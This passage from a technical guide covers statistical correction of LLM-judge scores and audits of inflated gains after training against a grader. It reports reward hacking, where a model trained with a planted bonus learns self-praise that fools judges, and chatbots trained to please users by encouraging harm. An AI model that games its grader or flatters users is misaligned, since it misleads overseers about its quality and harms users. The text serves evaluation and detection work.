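Here h is the desired half-width of the interval and r is the correlation between the grader's verdicts and the labels. In the example, r is 0.62, so using the grader's verdicts reduces the number of labels needed by 38%. An interval of ±3 points would still need about 630 labels.

The formula with t and f often does worse than ignoring the grader. When Lee and colleagues tested seven LLM judges on Chatbot Arena comparisons, none was accurate enough for the formula to beat the same number of human labels used alone. Their analysis implies that for the formula to do better, a judge equally accurate on right and wrong answers must be correct at least 85% of the time, even in the most favorable case, where half of the answers are right.

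They also give an example in which about 200 labels narrow the whole interval to less than 10 points. The pass rate there equals the false-positive rate, so the estimated accuracy is zero and the interval can't extend any lower. For the grader in the table, 200 labels would give an interval about 17 points wide.

To estimate a gain, the developer labels both models' answers to the same questions and applies PPI++ to the differences. In the $6,000 plan, 300 rated questions gave a standard error of up to 4 points. If judge C's differences correlate at 0.6 with the human ones, its scores on the other 700 questions would reduce the standard error to about 3.5 points.

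### Why old error rates fail

A grader's error rates, measured once, may not apply to a new model, because training on the grader's choices can change both t and f. Lee and colleagues show that the formula with t and f, unlike prediction-powered inference, stays unbiased when the share of right answers differs between the new answers and the labeled ones. This holds only if t and f stay the same.

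Zhou's experiment supplies realistic numbers. After training, accuracy is about 20%, and the judge accepts 96.5% of right answers and 90.6% of wrong ones, so it passes 0.20 × 0.965 + 0.80 × 0.906 = 91.8%. Before training, it accepted 96.4% and 65.1%. A developer who corrects the new pass rate with the old error rates gets:

(0.918 − 0.651)/(0.964 − 0.651) = 85%

The correction removes 7 points of a 72-point error but makes the result look more trustworthy. Subtracting the judge's old overstatement of 51 points removes more of the error but still gives 41%, about twice the true accuracy.

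Using fresh error rates gives the correct estimate of 20%. But t − f is now only 0.059, so a one-point error in the pass rate moves the estimate by 0.01/0.059, or 17 points. With 300 fresh labels and 2,000 unlabeled answers, the standard error is about 29 points, compared with 2.3 points for the 300 labels alone. PPI++ does as well as the labels alone, because its λ falls to about 0.1 when the judge passes right and wrong answers at nearly the same rate.

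The judge's error rates can also differ between models that nobody trained against it. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions, using Mistral Large as the judge. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher, but the judge's scores put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both scores with one shared set of error rates widened that gap to 33 points, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. t − f was only 0.09 for Gemma's answers, compared with 0.38 for Qwen's. PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at 14.9 points.

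A lack of significant difference between two models' error rates doesn't justify using the same rates for both. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate, and the confidence interval for the difference in t − f included zero. Correcting their scores with shared rates still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. A trained model and its untrained version therefore need separate labels too.

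A small check can show that old error rates no longer apply. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) labels some of the new model's outputs and tests whether the old calibration is still right on average. The calibration failed this test for a deliberately unhelpful model, whose answers it overrated. In Zhou's case, checking 50 wrong answers from the trained model would have been enough. If the false-positive rate were still 65%, the share of those answers the grader accepted would have a standard error of 7 points, and the actual rate had risen by 26 points.

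The old rates also don't apply to a new version of the judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared how successive versions of three open models scored the same machine-learning research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about 0.3 standard deviations. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, and 59% of the proposals in the top 30% changed when it replaced version 3.1. If one version scores the untrained model and another scores the trained model, the version change may account for the whole difference between their scores. The developer has to grade both models again with the same version.

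### Correcting a score without labels

Pombal and colleagues developed a correction, MINTADJUST, for cases where nobody can label the outputs. It replaces the compromised metric's score with a prediction of the score that metric would have given if it had not been used to produce the output.

They tested it on the Tower system that used COMET to choose its translations. First they took translations that Tower had produced without COMET's help and scored them with COMET, chrF, COMETKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX. They then trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to predict each translation's COMET score from the other four scores. For the system that used COMET, they predicted the COMET score in the same way and used the prediction in place of the real score.

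They scored the correction in the same way as the uncorrected metrics, by its agreement with human comparisons on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Method | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| COMET, uncorrected | 0.828 |
| MINTADJUST, four other metrics | 0.828 |
| MINTADJUST, four other metrics, trained on all other systems' translations | 0.835 |
| MINTADJUST, only metrics that use a reference translation | 0.851 |
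| MINTADJUST, only word- and character-matching metrics | 0.607 |

The main version of the correction made no difference overall, though it slightly improved agreement in comparisons with the strongest rivals, from 0.678 to 0.685. The best result, 0.866, came from combining reference-based metrics with training on all the other systems. But Pombal and colleagues compared these variants using the same human ratings used to compute the scores, so the best result is probably partly due to luck.

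The results depend heavily on which other metrics are used. With only word- and character-matching metrics, the correction was much worse than no correction, because these metrics are too poor at recognizing a good translation. The neural metrics are better at that, but any error they share with COMET carries over into the prediction. Even a perfect prediction would only recover COMET's ordinary score, including its usual mistakes. MINTADJUST may therefore help to rank systems when labels are unavailable, but it can't establish how large a gain is.

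### Testing the audit with a planted bias

An audit that finds no inflation may have missed it. One way to test the audit is to plant a known bias in the grader and see whether the audit detects it. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* introduces CHERRL, a testbed for this. One judge scores each answer normally, and a second adds a bonus of 0.5 if it finds a planted feature, such as self-praise or particular words. Training uses the sum of the score and the bonus, but the testbed records them separately.

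The planted inflation is therefore known exactly. If the share of answers with the feature rises from 5% to 85%, the inflation is 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.40, and an audit that reports 0.10 has missed most of it. The normal judge also makes errors, so its score still does not exactly measure true quality.

In the testbed, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on instruction-following with a bonus for self-praise scored 23.7 on IFBench, a benchmark of precise instructions, compared with 33.3 when trained without the bonus. On Arena-Hard, where an LLM judge compares answers, the self-praising model scored higher, 10.5 against 8.5, so a developer who used Arena-Hard as the audit would have preferred the model that was worse at following precise instructions.

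The paper also tested automatic detectors that were given the training outputs and total scores but not the scores' components. An AI agent that compared early and late checkpoints found the start of the exploitation in all six runs, with an average error of 20 training steps. A simpler monitor that examined one checkpoint at a time missed it in three of the six, with or without access to the scores. All six runs contained exploitation, so these results provide little evidence about false alarms.

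A team can adapt the test to a filtering pipeline by adding a bonus to the filter's scores for a harmless feature, such as restating the question. The team then trains one model on data filtered with the bonus and another on data filtered without it, and a colleague audits both without knowing which is which. Auditing the model trained without the bonus shows how often the audit raises a false alarm.

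The test is informative only if the planted feature spreads through the model's answers. In two of the testbed's eight settings, the model never exploited the bonus, perhaps because it so rarely produced the feature. Self-praise, which was less common in good answers than in bad ones, took 460 to 478 steps to spread. Planted words and friendly closing phrases, which were about equally common in both, spread within 116 steps. Passing the test is evidence only about errors like the planted one, and real errors may be much harder to describe.

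### Rating outputs from every stage

Human raters who know that an output comes late in training may expect it to be better, or look harder for faults. To avoid this, the CHERRL researchers took 120 outputs from before, around and after the start of exploitation in four runs, and shuffled them. Five of the researchers rated whether the planted feature was absent, emerging or dominant, without seeing the training step or the score. Pairs of raters agreed 85% of the time on average. The exercise shows that people can recognize a known fault, but it doesn't test whether they would discover an unknown one, because the raters knew which feature to look for.

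Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, checked their evaluation judge against blind human ratings. They trained 11 models in simulated conversations where a chatbot could please some users by encouraging harmful behavior or echoing their politics. One LLM judge supplied the reward, and a separate one, GPT-4.1-mini, scored how harmful the responses were. The three authors rated 150 responses without knowing the model, the training step or the judge's score. The evaluation judge's scores had an average correlation of 0.83 with the authors' ratings, about the same as the correlation between one author's ratings and those of the other two.

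The judge rated responses in two of the three kinds of conversation as less harmful than Eshuijs and colleagues did, so they rely on it for changes during training, not for absolute levels. That is reasonable if the judge's leniency stays constant, but a correlation across all responses can't show whether it does. To find out, a team can subtract the human rating from the judge's score for each output and average the differences for each stage of training. If the judge's scores are 3 points too high early in training and 9 points too high at the end, 6 points of the rise are inflation.

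### What a report should disclose

Fiedler recommends that reports of LLM-judge results state whether the scores are corrected, how many labels the correction uses, which model's outputs were labeled, and what the confidence intervals cover. Reports on models trained on filtered data need further details. The right-hand column suggests what to assume when a report omits a detail.

| What to disclose | If it is missing, assume that |
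|---|---|
| The exact version and instructions of every grader that filtered data, chose checkpoints or supplied the score, and any known links between them | The same grader, or a close relative, did all three jobs |
| The value of n or the threshold, the number of rounds, and how many versions of the model the evaluating grader scored | The published score is the highest of several |
| Scores for the untrained model and a random-data control, from the same grader version on the same questions | Part of the gain would have come from training on unfiltered data |
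| The grader's t and f on the trained model's outputs, with the number of labels | Any correction uses out-of-date error rates |
| A confidence interval, and whether it covers questions, labels and training runs | A gain of a few points could be chance |
| Refusals, answer length and accuracy by type of question | The average could hide a serious loss |

A missing detail doesn't make a claim false, and a reader can often judge how likely it is that the whole gain is inflation. If accuracy did not change and the grader already accepted nearly all right answers, the false-positive rate must have risen by:

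gain in pass rate / (1 − accuracy)

For a model with 50% accuracy, a 20-point rise in the false-positive rate would explain a 10-point gain. The false-positive rate of Zhou's judge rose by 25 points, so such a gain isn't convincing without labels. At 90% accuracy, even a 4-point gain would require a 40-point rise, so some of the gain is more likely to be real. Without an independent estimate of accuracy, the reader can't make this calculation, and the score shows only that the grader rates the new model higher.
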